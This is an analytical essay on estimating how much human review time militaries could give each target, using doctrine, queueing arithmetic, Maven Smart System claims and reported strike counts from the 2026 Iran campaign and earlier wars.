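# Estimating review time per target from reported strike volumes and staffing

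## What is being estimated, and who reviews a target

An estimate of review time per target is a rough measure of the human attention that an army could have given to each person, building, object or place on its lists for possible attack. If ten reviewers each work eight hours on a day when 100 targets come before them, they have 80 hours in total, or 48 minutes per target. The same division with real figures for targets and staff gives the available review time, which is the average staff time that reviewers could have spent on each target. Only records or testimony can establish the actual review time, which is the time they did spend.

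Outsiders have to estimate review time because armies keep their review records secret, though they announce how many targets they strike. In September 2026 Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a conference that U.S. forces had struck 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 342 a day, during Operation Epic Fury, the campaign against Iran that began that February (Harper, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, 2026). Converting that rate into minutes per target requires knowing how many people checked the targets, which Harper's article doesn't include. The article gives only the number of people who use the Maven Smart System, the Palantir platform that Stanley credited with helping, which is more than 100,000. But the Pentagon is giving accounts to all its commands and to the National Guard Bureau, and nothing suggests that every user reviews targets.

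Specialists seem to know little more. In Just Security's *Expert Q&A*, a 2026 primer on targeting in the Iran war, lawyers explain how verification normally works but decline to speculate about how it worked in that war. Some of the procedures are also closed to the public. ALSSA's *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Dynamic Targeting* (2022), the American services' shared manual for attacks decided at short notice, has restricted distribution, with appendices on a classified network. *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, November 2026) lists questions for legislators to put to the Pentagon about AI in targeting and the protections against civilian harm.

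### The path of a target

The general design of the review is public, at least for the United States. *JP 3-60* (2018), the Joint Chiefs of Staff's manual on joint targeting, sets out a cycle of six phases, and some of the steps can run at the same time. A planned target goes through roughly the following checks.

A target starts as a proposal from intelligence analysts and targeteers (the specialists who prepare targets). They study an enemy's forces or industries as a system, pick out something whose loss would matter, and open an electronic folder for the intelligence, plans and legal notes on it. When the folder meets the command's standards, the target becomes a candidate.

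Agencies from the wider intelligence community may then vet the candidate, checking whether it is what the folder describes. The Joint Chiefs make this step optional and reserve it for targets that carry a high risk of mistaken identity or that may serve civilians as well as the enemy. They advise against vetting every target because that would strain the agencies and draw effort away from the risky cases. The agencies' doubts do not bind the commander. After any vetting, a validation board or similar body considers whether the candidate serves the commander's objectives and complies with the law of war and the rules of engagement, the orders that govern when troops may use force.

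The American process deliberately gives some targets more attention than others. In the fictional example, reviewers might spend three hours on each of 20 difficult targets, which would use 60 of their 80 hours and leave 15 minutes for each of the other 80 targets. The average would still be 48 minutes, although no target would receive that amount of time.

Trained and certified staff estimate civilian harm once planners have an idea of which weapon they would use, because the estimate depends on the weapon. The Joint Chiefs want a separate estimate for each type of weapon under consideration. If the expected harm passes a set threshold, the case goes up to the Secretary of Defense or the President, so people who would not be counted among a headquarters' reviewers also spend time on it.

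Lawyers take part in reviewing a target when the board validates it, when planners choose weapons and when an attack is under way. The Joint Chiefs want a legal adviser to be immediately available and consulted at every level of command.

The commander then decides, which in the American process usually means approving, rejecting or changing a prioritised draft list of targets after a briefing that summarises the plan. One decision can therefore cover a great many targets, and the commander may spend very little time on each, even where the staff has spent days. The draft may also hold more targets than the available forces can attack in the period, so staff draw a cut line to mark how far down the list they expect to get. Reviewers have spent time on the targets below the line, but those targets may never appear in a count of strikes.

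The units that plan and fly the mission, and those who direct them, make the last check. They confirm the target's identity and location, and whether attacking it still makes sense. They must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is no longer lawful. A target can lose its lawful status without any change to its folder. On the first day of the Iran war, a Tomahawk missile hit a girls' elementary school in Minab. According to Just Security, the site had been a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guards many years earlier but was undeniably civilian when the missile struck. Just Security does not say how much review the site received, or when.

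### Where software comes in

Software plays a larger role at the start of this path than at the end. By 2018, according to the Joint Chiefs, targeteers were already running automated searches of intelligence databases for possible targets. A web service assembled target folders from several databases on request. Models traced how damage would spread through a system, for example from an electrical grid to the fuel plants that depend on it. Other programs used a target's size, shape and hardness, along with the conditions of the attack, to work out which weapons would be effective. Approved lists then went to the forces electronically. No single tool covered the whole process, and the Joint Chiefs do not list the lawyer's opinion or the commander's decision among the automated elements. They also warn targeteers against relying on automation in place of their own expertise.

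Maven, a later-generation system, analyses intelligence reports and data from satellites, drones, radars and other sensors to identify potential targets, according to Brian Hudson's *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026). Software therefore helps propose targets, and it also brings them to reviewers sooner. Witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to keep control of AI-enabled decisions, because AI shortens the time people have to intervene (Oliverio, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, 2026).

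If software proposes targets faster and the staff stays the same size, fewer minutes are available per target. But software that gathers the contents of a folder saves people that work, so ten minutes of reading may accomplish as much as an hour of searching. Dividing hours by targets captures only the first effect.

### Advisers and commanders

A legal adviser gives an opinion on whether an attack would be lawful, and the commander can ask for that opinion at any point. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-84, Legal Support to Operations* states that lawyers review proposed targets and identify legal considerations, while the commander makes the final decision to strike. When a target appears suddenly, the adviser considers whether the data are good enough to identify it, whether the attack complies with the law and the rules of engagement, and whether the right authority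 has approved it.

The same doctrine shows that lawyers can spend only part of their working day on targets. In an air operations centre, the headquarters that plans and directs an air campaign, the legal team is separate from the divisions and serves all of them. Besides reviewing targets, its members advise on long-range strategy, the recovery of stranded personnel, and overflight and landing rights, and they look into possible violations of the law of war. Paralegals help, but only the lawyers may give a legal opinion. If two of the ten reviewers in the fictional example were lawyers, they would have 16 hours a day between them, or 9.6 minutes per target, assuming they did no other work.

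Israel divides the work in a similar way, John Merriam writes in Articles of War's *Israel* (2023). Merriam, a U.S. Army lawyer, visited the Israeli military in 2015 with the law professor Michael Schmitt. Planners propose targets, and lawyers from the military's International Law Department review each one. They check whether it qualifies as a military objective and whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage (the proportionality test). When fighting breaks out, more specialists join them, including reservists, so the number of lawyers in peacetime is a poor guide to the number in war. Merriam had no inside information on Israel's strikes in Gaza in 2023, so his account is good evidence of how Israel designed its legal review but weak evidence of how well the review held up under the load of that war.

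### Planned targets and targets that appear

How long a target can wait for review depends mostly on when the army finds it. Deliberate targeting covers targets that planners know about in advance, typically hours or days before the attack, which leaves time for intelligence collection and legal review. Dynamic targeting covers targets that turn up during operations, or that planners had not meant to attack in the current cycle. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* says that planners can schedule attacks on most mobile targets too, so it is a mistake to equate deliberate targeting with buildings and dynamic targeting with vehicles, as people often do.

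Staff may already have examined a target before a fast decision to attack it. The Joint Chiefs distinguish targets that nobody expected from targets that were already on a list but had not yet come up for attack. They also recognise "on-call" targets, where planners prepare the attack in advance and crews carry it out once they locate the target. Unexpected targets are harder because staff may know them in less detail when the attack goes ahead, although the general standards for intelligence are the same. Just Security stresses that the legal standards do not change with the speed of the decision.

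For deliberate targets, the gap between review and attack can be long. Smith's *The Continued Evolution of Air Force Targeting* follows American targeting through six air campaigns, including Bosnia and Iraq. NATO staff began preparing target folders for Bosnia in 1993. By 1995 they had developed 444 targets, of which a joint UN and NATO board approved 87 for one planned campaign. The bombing lasted from 30 August to 14 September 1995. Dividing the staff hours of those two weeks by the number of targets attacked would leave out nearly all the preparation. The American plan for Iraq contained 4,000 potential targets by 2002. In early 2003, targeteers and other experts met at two conferences to review every target selected and refine every aimpoint, the exact point a munition is meant to hit. The air campaign opened on 21 March.

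In Kosovo in 1999, by contrast, the target list grew from 250 in the first plan to 976 by the end of the 78-day campaign. Staff therefore had to find and approve some 726 targets during the war, about nine a day, and Smith reports that they were short of trained analysts and that NATO's approvals came slowly. Because the wartime staff hours had to cover most of the work, dividing hours by targets would be far closer to the truth for Kosovo than for Bosnia. An outsider could not tell this from the two totals alone.

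### The duty to verify

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, obliges those who plan or decide upon an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military objective and not civilians or civilian objects. The United States, Israel and Iran have not joined the treaty, but according to Just Security, its core rules on targeting generally reflect customary law, which binds every state. Just Security describes verification as a continuous requirement, from the first work on a target to the attack itself. The Red Cross and some experts hold that customary law also demands "constant care" to spare civilians throughout military operations, but the United States does not accept this.

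The article sets no number of minutes. The duty is limited to what is "feasible", Queguiner notes in a survey of the precautions an attacker must take, and that changes with the circumstances. Israel and the United States both judge a commander's conclusion about a target by whether it was reasonable given the information available at the time. Merriam writes in Articles of War that more time and staff can give a clearer picture of a target, but that both are in very short supply in large-scale combat. On this reading, five minutes might be enough to review a tank firing in open country, while a day might be too little for an apartment block if the attack could have waited and another day of watching would have shown who lived there.

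The legal duty to verify a target falls on those who plan an attack as well as those who decide on it. Analysts and planners have to verify the target too, so an estimate that counts only lawyers' hours will leave out much of the checking the law requires.

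## The formula, and what its answer means

The calculation of available review time takes five inputs:

available review time = (headcount × share who review × hours per day × share of those hours spent reviewing) ÷ targets reviewed per day

Headcount is the number of people working in the unit on a given day. The share who review excludes people who plan flights, run the networks or do other work that doesn't involve checking targets. Hours per day is the length of a shift, and the second share excludes the time reviewers spend on other duties. The number of targets includes every target reviewers looked at, even those they rejected.

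The ten reviewers in the earlier example might belong to a headquarters of 40 people, a quarter of whom review targets. If the reviewers work 12-hour shifts and spend two-thirds of that time reviewing, they have 40 × 1/4 × 12 × 2/3 = 80 hours, which is again 48 minutes for each of 100 targets. Because the inputs are multiplied, an error in one changes the answer in the same proportion. If only five of the 40 people reviewed targets, the answer would halve to 24 minutes.

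Staff hours are easy to miscalculate from a reported headcount. A report that a cell has 20 people may mean 20 people in all, or 20 desks staffed day and night. Twenty people on 12-hour shifts work 240 hours a day, while staffing 20 desks day and night takes 480.

The share of time spent reviewing is harder to estimate, partly because it depends on what counts as review. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington research institute CSIS, quotes Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who was the founding director of the Pentagon's Project Maven. Cukor said that before such software, staff spent "like 3 percent" of their time analysing data, because gathering it took the other 97 percent. In the fictional headquarters, 3 percent would leave about two minutes per target. The number is only an impression, because Cukor was speaking loosely in an interview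 about a problem that the programme was meant to solve. It also treats gathering data as separate from analysis, and in targeting the two overlap. Someone who calls up last week's imagery to see whether soldiers still use a building is gathering data and verifying the target at once. If all 12 hours counted as review, each target would get more than an hour. An estimate therefore has to state which tasks it includes, and a comparison of review time before and after new software has to include the same tasks both times.

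A daily average also hides busy periods. If 50 of the 100 targets arrived within one hour and could not wait, the ten reviewers would have 12 minutes per target.

### When several people check the same target

The 48 minutes are staff time, the sum of what everyone could have spent on a target. If four reviewers check each target, each of them has 12 minutes on average. Dividing the time equally makes sense only if all four do the same job. Otherwise, it is better to apply the formula to each group separately. The two lawyers among the ten reviewers together had 9.6 minutes per target, which leaves 38.4 minutes for the other eight. If those eight work in pairs, each member of a pair has 19.2 minutes.

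This matters when comparing an estimate with testimony. A reviewer who recalls spending ten minutes on each target is describing only their own time. Ten minutes would be consistent with an estimate of 48 minutes of staff time per target if four or five people each spent about that long, but far below it if the reviewer worked alone.

### Staff time, intervals and elapsed time

Published figures often give the interval between decisions instead of the staff time per target. The fictional headquarters decides on 100 targets in eight hours of reviewing, or one every 4.8 minutes. With ten reviewers working in parallel, the staff time per target is ten times the interval, or 48 minutes. If the headquarters doubled both its reviewers and its targets, the interval would fall to 2.4 minutes, but each target could still receive 48 minutes of staff time. Estimating review time from an interval therefore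 requires the number of reviewers.

Elapsed time, which runs from a target's proposal to its approval and includes waiting, is different again. A result from the mathematics of queues, known as Little's law, connects it to the pace of decisions:

items in process = arrival rate × time in process

Little and Graves (2008), in *Little's Law*, illustrate the formula with a toll plaza in Boston. If one car arrives every second and an average of 20 cars are at the booths, each car spends an average of 20 seconds there, even though cars leave one second apart.

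*Little's Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary* (Little, 2011) gives a short proof of the law for a system that is empty at the start and end of the period. Applied to targets, if N arrive during a day of length T and spend a total time A in process, the average time in process is A/N and the arrival rate is N/T. Their product, A/T, is the average number of targets in process. The result does not depend on the order in which staff take up the targets or on how evenly the targets arrive.

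Suppose a large headquarters approves 600 targets an hour, one every six seconds, and has 1,800 in process at any moment. Each target spends an average of three hours in process, but the time spent reviewing it depends on the number of reviewers. With 60 reviewers, the headquarters could give each target six minutes of review, which is much longer than the six seconds between approvals but much shorter than the three hours in process. The file would lie untouched for the rest of that time. For one person to work on each target for the full three hours, the headquarters would need 1,800 reviewers.

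The formula for available review time applies Little's law without counting waiting time. If each reviewer works on one target at a time, the number of targets under review equals the number of busy reviewers. So 60 busy reviewers divided by 600 targets an hour gives a tenth of an hour, or six minutes, per target.

Real headquarters overlap their work in this way. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes in a 2026 report that American planners traditionally take 72 hours to prepare each day's air sorties. If they start a new plan every day, about three are in progress at once, and the headquarters can issue one every 24 hours even though each takes 72 hours to prepare.

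Little also proves a version for systems that already hold items when the period begins. The equation still holds exactly, but the time in process includes only time within the period. For the Bosnian campaign, that time would exclude the preparation before the bombing began. An outsider also needs two of the three quantities to find the third, so estimating elapsed time from a count of strikes requires some idea of how many targets were awaiting a decision.

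When American officers describe faster targeting, they usually mean elapsed time. In 2000 General John Jumper, who then led the Air Force's Air Combat Command, set a goal of striking urgent targets within "single-digit minutes". The Army's 18th Airborne Corps later developed the Maven Smart System in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. In the first, in late 2020, an algorithm found an inflatable tank in satellite imagery and the system passed the data to a Marine missile unit. Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* quotes a general who said that this transfer took 743 minutes, and that by August 2024 it took less than one. Breaking Defense's *AI ‘unchained’* (2025) says the head of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which runs part of Maven, reported that the time between sensing a target and engaging it fell from hours to minutes in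 another exercise.

None of these figures shows how long people spent checking. Somebody may have looked at the inflatable tank for 30 seconds in both versions of the exercise. A short elapsed time does limit how much time they could have spent. If 20 people handle a new target from start to finish in one minute, they spend at most 20 minutes of staff time on it. A long elapsed time sets no minimum, because a file can wait a week before someone spends a minute reading it.

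### Checks in sequence and in parallel

Doing the checks at the same time instead of one after another shortens elapsed time without necessarily changing staff time. Suppose an analyst needs 20 minutes for a target, a specialist in civilian harm needs 18, and a lawyer needs 10. If they work one after another, the review takes 48 minutes, plus any waiting between desks. If they work at the same time, it takes 20 minutes, the length of the longest check. Staff time is 48 minutes either way.

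Working in parallel can waste staff time, however. If the analyst finds that the target is a misidentified farm building, the other two have already spent time on it, whereas a headquarters working in sequence could have dropped it before they began. Some checks also have to wait for others. For example, the weapon has to be chosen before civilian harm can be estimated.

The slowest step in a sequence limits the overall pace. The two lawyers in the example have 16 hours a day between them, so at ten minutes per target they can clear 96 targets a day. If 100 arrive every day, the backlog grows by four a day, however many analysts the headquarters employs. The formula would not show this backlog because it averages over the whole staff.

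A simulation can represent such queues. *Time Sensitive/Dynamic Targeting Analysis Techniques and Results* (Newman, Sokoly and colleagues, 2005) describes one built for the U.S. Air Force to model targets that staff must handle outside the normal planning cycle. The team, from the contractor SRA International, used commercial software originally designed to model factories and based the simulation on Air Force procedures, interviews with veterans of Afghanistan and Iraq, and visits to headquarters. In the simulation, images arrive from aircraft, intelligence staff pick out possible targets, and the cases then move between desks in the air operations centre. For each desk, it records how long a task waits, how long someone works on it, and the total.

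In a sample run, a case took between 8 and 29 minutes from nomination to the release of orders, with an average of just under 20. These are elapsed times, so the staff time per case could be shorter if cases mostly sat in queues, or longer if several people worked on each at once. Newman and colleagues also warn that a faster tool at one desk may move the bottleneck to the next desk, with no overall gain.

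One tool they tested, Gridlock, produces precise coordinates from an image in a few clicks, a job that had been slow and laborious. In the simulation, it quadrupled the number of targets that staff could process, though only for fixed points on the ground and certain precision weapons. With the same staff, the available review time calculated from the formula would fall by three-quarters. But much of that lost time would have been spent measuring coordinates, so staff might still examine the target's identity as closely as before.

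The simulation is better evidence of how such a process works than of how long it takes. Newman and colleagues checked it mainly by asking their Air Force customers for comments and by using it in exercises. They had only recently received the electronic records of targeting in the 2003 Iraq war and had not yet added them to the model.

### A thousand decisions an hour

The best-known calculation of this kind concerns the Maven Smart System. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir became the main contractor. According to CSIS, the system combines intelligence from many sources on one map. Computer-vision models draw yellow boxes around possible targets in satellite or drone images. A user can select a target, compare the forces available to strike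 it, order the strike and watch the result. Staff used to do this across eight or nine systems, moving detections between them by hand.

Kevin Baker (2026), in *Kill Chain*, an essay on the Iran war, writes that by 2024 the stated goal was a thousand targeting decisions an hour. That is one decision every 3.6 seconds. Baker adds that each of the 20 soldiers who used Maven in the exercises would have to make one decision every 72 seconds. The 3.6 seconds is the interval between decisions across the whole cell, while the 72 seconds is the staff time per decision. The formula gives 72 seconds if all 20 people review targets for the full hour and only one person reviews each target.

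The arithmetic is right, but the inputs come from different places. For the exercises, Baker cites Probasco's *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), a study of how the Army developed Maven. Probasco writes that Army leaders hope to meet "a new vision for firing units" of making a thousand high-quality decisions in an hour. Those decisions include dismissing targets as well as choosing them. The figure of roughly 20 people comes from a separate demonstration, in which the corps matched the performance of a much larger cell from 2003. Probasco gives no hourly rate for that demonstration and does not say that a cell of 20 would make the thousand decisions.

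Defense News' *This system could allow small Army teams to hit 1,000 targets* (2024) put the two numbers together before Baker did. It summarised one goal as enabling a team of 20 or fewer to identify and strike a thousand targets an hour. The Army Times article, which appeared the same month under nearly the same headline, reports the goal as helping "a commander" to process a thousand tactical decisions an hour and mentions the 20 soldiers separately. The Defense News summary therefore also changed decisions into strikes. Neither article quotes an officer saying that the Army wants small teams to work at that pace, though the Army may well want this.

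The missing details could make the figure much lower or higher than 72 seconds. If only half of the 20 people reviewed targets, and for only half of the hour, they would have 18 seconds per decision. If two of them also had to check each target, each would have nine seconds. But "firing units" is plural, so the thousand decisions may have been spread across several units. If ten units with 20 reviewers each made them, the figure would be 12 minutes.

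We cannot tell from a goal that counts dismissals how long reviewers would spend on the targets they approve. Suppose that 900 of the thousand candidates were plainly unsuitable, such as duplicates or civilian lorries, and that reviewers dismissed each in ten seconds. That would take two and a half of the 20 staff hours and leave ten and a half minutes for each of the other 100. The share of dismissals here is invented, and a real one might be much lower.

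There is also no good evidence that the Army has reached the goal. In May 2025 the head of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency still called it a "new vision", according to Breaking Defense. Vision of Humanity (2026), a website of the Institute for Economics and Peace, repeats the 3.6 seconds and suggests that Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the campaign against Iran, confirmed that the benchmark was met. Cooper had said that AI could turn processes that once took hours or days into seconds. That describes elapsed time, which doesn't show whether a process runs ten times an hour or a thousand.

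Known totals from the war are well below a thousand an hour. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to CSIS, which is about 42 an hour, or one every 86 seconds. Katrina Manson, a journalist who wrote a book on Project Maven, told GZERO Media (2026) that the system could process about 1,000 targets a day before it included large language models and 5,000 afterwards, or about 208 an hour. Reviewers could have made decisions faster than the strike total suggests, since it leaves out targets they dismissed.

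Baker first describes the thousand decisions an hour as a goal, but later treats them as the way the war was run. Baker argues that a simple web search would have revealed the girls' school in Minab, and that nobody was going to make one at that pace. But Baker also quotes a former senior defence official who said that the building had been on a target list for years. If so, staff had years to check it, and the pace of decisions on the first day of the war cannot explain why nobody corrected the entry earlier. Baker's other explanation is that the military database still classified the building as a military facility and had not been updated since at least 2013. Staff could have found the mistake in a few minutes with a current map, but might have missed it even if they had spent longer on the database entry.

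### Eighty targets an hour

A smaller number may be more informative about how people use Maven, because it describes one person's work. In Manson's Bloomberg report, *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military with Project Maven* (February 2024), a U.S. officer estimated that he could sign off on 80 targets an hour with Maven and 30 without it. That is 45 seconds per target instead of 120.

If one person does nothing but make these decisions, the time spent on each equals the interval between them, so the calculation needs no guess about headcount. The 45-second figure is still one officer's estimate rather than the result of a timed trial, and it covers only the sign-off. If analysts had spent an hour preparing each target, the total staff time per target would fall from 62 minutes to 60 minutes and 45 seconds. If nobody had examined the targets before they reached the officer, the 45 seconds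 would be the entire human review.

The estimate allows a rough check on the Army's goal. For 20 people to make a thousand decisions an hour, each would have to make 50, or one every 72 seconds. That is between the officer's two rates of 30 and 80 an hour. Signing off on a thousand targets in an hour would take 13 such officers at the higher rate and 34 at the lower. A fairly small group could therefore do it, as long as other people or the software had already found and examined the targets. If the 20 people also had to do that work, they would have to fit it into the same 72 seconds per target.

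## Counting the targets: what reported volumes measure

The formula uses the number of targets that reviewers looked at, which armies rarely publish. They usually report some combination of targets proposed, targets struck, strikes and munitions. Suppose the ten reviewers, with 80 hours between them, look at 130 proposals and approve 100. Aircraft then hit 80 of those targets in 120 strikes, using 200 munitions. Each proposal could have received about 37 minutes of staff time. An outsider who divided the 80 hours by targets struck would get 60 minutes, by strikes 40 minutes, and by munitions 24 minutes.

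### Four counts and no fixed ratio

There is no standard way to convert between counts of strikes, munitions and targets. One strike can release several munitions, and several strikes can hit one target (Airwars, *Record pace of strikes in Iran bombing campaign*, 2026). Airwars, which monitors civilian harm in wars, faced this problem in March 2026 when it compared the first days of the Iran war with earlier campaigns. The United States had announced more than 2,000 targets in four days. Israel had announced 2,500 strikes and more than 5,000 bombs, but only partial counts of targets. Airwars estimated that Israel had also hit about 2,000 targets in four days, assuming it had kept up its reported first-day pace of 500. By this estimate, the two countries together hit roughly 1,000 targets a day.

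That was more than twice the pace of the first weeks in Gaza, and the four-day total exceeded what the coalition against the Islamic State hit in its first six months. In Yemen in 2025, American forces hit about 20 targets a day over 52 days. Only the campaign in Lebanon in September 2024 came close to the pace in Iran. Israel reported 1,600 targets there in the first 24 hours, but the daily number fell to 280 later that week. The gaps between most of these campaigns are so wide that the ranking is probably right even if some of the counts are poor, but estimating minutes per target requires more accurate counts.

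Israel's later figures show how uncertain the early ones were. According to The Jerusalem Post (2026), the Israeli military counted about 4,000 targets over 38 days in Iran, with 6,700 components, hit in 10,800 attacks with 18,000 bombs. One target might be an entire base with several buildings. These totals work out to 4.5 bombs per target, whereas Airwars' numbers for the first four days imply about 2.5. Israel may have used more bombs per target later on, or it may have counted smaller things as targets at the start. It claimed 750 targets in Tehran alone in the first 100 hours, yet the military's own summary, *Operation Roaring Lion* (IDF, 2026), lists just over 670 high-value sites there for the whole campaign, along with more than 2,700 components.

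The American ratio of munitions to targets was much lower in the same weeks. Admiral Cooper told the Senate in May 2026 that his forces had used 13,629 munitions, according to a transcript from Senator Gillibrand's office. Medill, Northwestern University's journalism school, reported that number alongside a total of more than 13,000 targets, or about one munition per target. Israel Hayom's *Israel reveals numbers behind Operation Roaring Lion* (2026) reports that the Israeli military put American munitions at about 17,000, or 1.3 per target. Part of the difference between the two countries may come from what each counts as a target. Gulf News' *Day-and-night strikes hit 2,000 targets in Iran to crush IRGC* reports that American targets included individual missile batteries, radars and launchers, and Israel might have counted several of those as components of one base.

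Counts of targets can differ even for a single campaign. For Israel's 12-day war with Iran in June 2025, Airwars cites an official figure of 900 targets, while Iran International's *Israel struck over 1,480 targets in Iran during 12-day war* (2025) relies on Israeli media and defence sources. Using the lower figure makes the estimated review time per target 64 percent longer.

### A measured case: Iraq in 2003

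*Operation IRAQI FREEDOM* (U.S. Air Force, 2003), a statistical summary published by the American air headquarters for the invasion of Iraq, gives an unusually full set of counts. It covers 30 days from 19 March 2003, and its unit is the aimpoint. The table divides a hypothetical 10,000 staff hours by each count.

| What is counted | Number | Minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| Aimpoints proposed | 30,542 | 20 |
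| Aimpoints on the prioritised target list | 25,240 | 24 |
| Aimpoints struck | 19,898 | 30 |
| Aimpoints struck, without kill boxes and close air support | 4,306 | 139 |
| Munitions, without gun ammunition | 29,199 | 21 |

The largest gap comes from the 15,592 aimpoints that aircraft struck in support of nearby troops or in kill boxes, areas where crews look for targets themselves. Crews and controllers at the front would have done much of the checking for those attacks, so an estimate for the headquarters staff should probably leave most of them out. This isn't apparent from the total alone.

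The Air Force put the ratio of munitions to aimpoints at about 3 to 2, which agrees with the numbers in the table. This ratio is an average over very different weapons and attacks, and it does not apply to targets. CSIS's *$3.7 Billion*, an estimate of the cost of the Iran war's first 100 hours, gives the Iraqi ratio as 1.5 munitions "for each target". Since a target can have several aimpoints, the number of munitions per target was probably higher than that. CSIS gives a ratio of 1.3 for the NATO campaign in Libya, where every munition was guided.

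The difference between the first two rows, 5,302 aimpoints, is also not a reliable measure of how many aimpoints reviewers rejected. For Iraqi missiles and weapons of mass destruction, the headquarters recorded 1,515 aimpoints proposed but 1,840 on the list, so staff must have moved aimpoints between categories or counted them differently at the two stages.

### Which way each error pushes the answer

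Undercounting targets makes the available review time per target look longer than it was, and overcounting does the reverse.

Leaving out rejected proposals overstates the review time per target. If reviewers reject one proposal in five, dividing total review time by the number of approved targets gives an estimate 25 percent too high. Leaving out approved targets that were never attacked also makes the estimate too high.

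Repeat attacks move the estimate in the other direction. Dividing by Israel's 10,800 attacks instead of its 4,000 targets would cut the estimated time per target by almost two-thirds. Some of that cut may be justified, because a second attack needs its own check. Someone has to assess the damage from the first, and civilians may have moved in since. But nobody has to rebuild the target folder. A total of targets may also include repeats. Klare (2026) writes in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that Maven can take damage reports and produce new target lists within minutes. If a building that survived one attack goes back on a list, an army might count it as one target or two.

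Counting aimpoints as targets also makes review time per target look too short. Suppose staff spend an hour establishing that an airbase is in military use, then five minutes on each of its 20 aimpoints. They have spent 160 minutes on the base, but if the army reports it as 20 targets, they appear to have spent eight minutes on each. Neither figure fully describes the work, because staff established military use once for the whole base and then reviewed each aimpoint separately.

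Totals that mix air, artillery and naval fire are hard to use when the staff figure covers only one of them. On 11 March 2026, Cooper put the total at more than 5,500 targets, including over 60 ships, Israel National News reported. Army and Marine rocket units were also hitting depots and sinking ships. Dividing an air headquarters' staff hours by the full total would count targets that other people may have reviewed, making the review time per target look too short. Israel's figures for Lebanon in the same weeks are even harder to use. The military's summary lists more than 5,000 targets, about 14,900 artillery strikes and "over 10,000 total strikes", a total that cannot include all the artillery.

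Officials also publish numbers to impress, which usually inflates the count. The total of 13,000 appeared in the White House's *Peace Through Strength* (2026), a release celebrating the campaign. Two days into the war, General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that American forces had delivered tens of thousands of munitions, according to the transcript in Iran Watch's *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs* (2026). But Cooper's figure for the first 100 hours was "more than 2,000".

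On 13 March Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth claimed that the American and Israeli air forces had struck over 15,000 targets. At the same briefing, which Iran Watch transcribed, Caine gave the American total as more than 6,000, leaving about 9,000 for Israel. But FDD's Long War Journal's *Israel conducts 7,600+ strikes on Iran in 13 days* (2026) reports that Israel claimed only 7,600 strikes that day, and JNS's *Over 3,000 targets hit in Iran since start of ‘Operation Roaring Lion’* (2026) reports that its count of targets had only just passed 3,000 later in March. Hegseth may have added Israeli strikes to American targets, though even that makes only about 13,600. Counting targets for both countries would have given roughly 9,000 at most.

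News reports then change the labels. Defense One's *Hegseth declares ‘decisive military victory’ in Iran, says U.S. is ‘hanging around’* (2026) reported the 13,000 targets as strikes, and a New York Times story in the Miami Herald (2026) reported Cooper's 13,629 munitions as strikes. A changed label can also make the number of strikes look far too small. The Jerusalem Post reported on 31 March that Israel had carried out more than 800 airstrikes with about 16,000 munitions. The military had called these 800 "strike sorties", and they were probably waves of many aircraft, since the military had already counted about 8,500 individual strikes two weeks earlier.

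### Why a target bank breaks the division

Many armies keep a target bank, a stock of targets that staff have prepared and approved in advance. When the bank is large, the number of targets struck in a month says little about the number reviewed that month. If aircraft hit each target only once, and targets leave the bank only when they are struck, the two are related as follows:

targets reviewed = targets struck + targets rejected + (bank at the end − bank at the start)

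Suppose an army begins a month with 3,000 targets in its bank and ends it with 500. During the month it strikes 4,000 and rejects 400. Its staff therefore reviewed 4,000 + 400 − 2,500 = 1,900 targets. If they had 1,900 hours for review, they could have spent an hour on each target. Dividing those hours by the 4,000 targets struck would give 28.5 minutes.

In peacetime, dividing staff time by the number of targets struck instead overestimates review time per target, because staff also review targets that nobody strikes. If an army adds 2,000 targets to its bank in a year and attacks ten of them, this calculation attributes the whole year's work to those ten.

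The wartime staff still do the last check before an attack. That check may be a quick look at recent imagery or a full second review, and the formula doesn't show which.

### The American campaign against Iran

Operation Epic Fury is a large-scale example of the problem. U.S. Central Command (CENTCOM), the headquarters responsible for the Middle East, issued running totals of targets struck. The first two figures come from Caine and Cooper, the day 13 figure from CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet The First 13 Days* (2026), and the two after it from later CENTCOM sheets.

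| Time since the start | Targets struck (rounded) | Average per day since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 100 hours | 2,000 | 320 |
| 13 days | 6,000 | 450 |
| 29 days | 11,000 | 310 |
| 38 days | 13,000 | 220 |

The daily rates are rough because most of the totals are minimums such as "13,000+". If the true total after 38 days was 13,900, the last rate would be about 320 instead of 220. Hegseth spoke of more than 800 strikes on 7 April alone, and it isn't clear how many new targets they added. The 13,000 figure also doesn't cover the whole war. *US strikes Iranian missile, drone, radar sites* (Sampson, 2026) reported that American attacks resumed in June, and *US military carries out new targeted strikes on Iran* (AP, 2026) reported that limited ones were still going on in November.

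If 100 people each spent eight hours a day reviewing these targets, they would work 800 hours a day in total. That would allow 48 minutes per target for the first day's 1,000 targets, or two hours and 20 minutes per target at the average of 342 a day.

The 48 minutes do not measure the actual review time per target, because review could have begun long before the strikes. Caine said that the operation followed months, "and in some cases, years", of planning against these targets. On the first day American forces worked from a long-standing CENTCOM list, according to CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks*. If the same 100 people had spent the previous 60 days reviewing those 1,000 targets, each target could have received 48 hours of staff time. That figure is no better established, since the staff may have had other work and other targets, and a target can be on a list for years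 without careful review, as the school at Minab showed.

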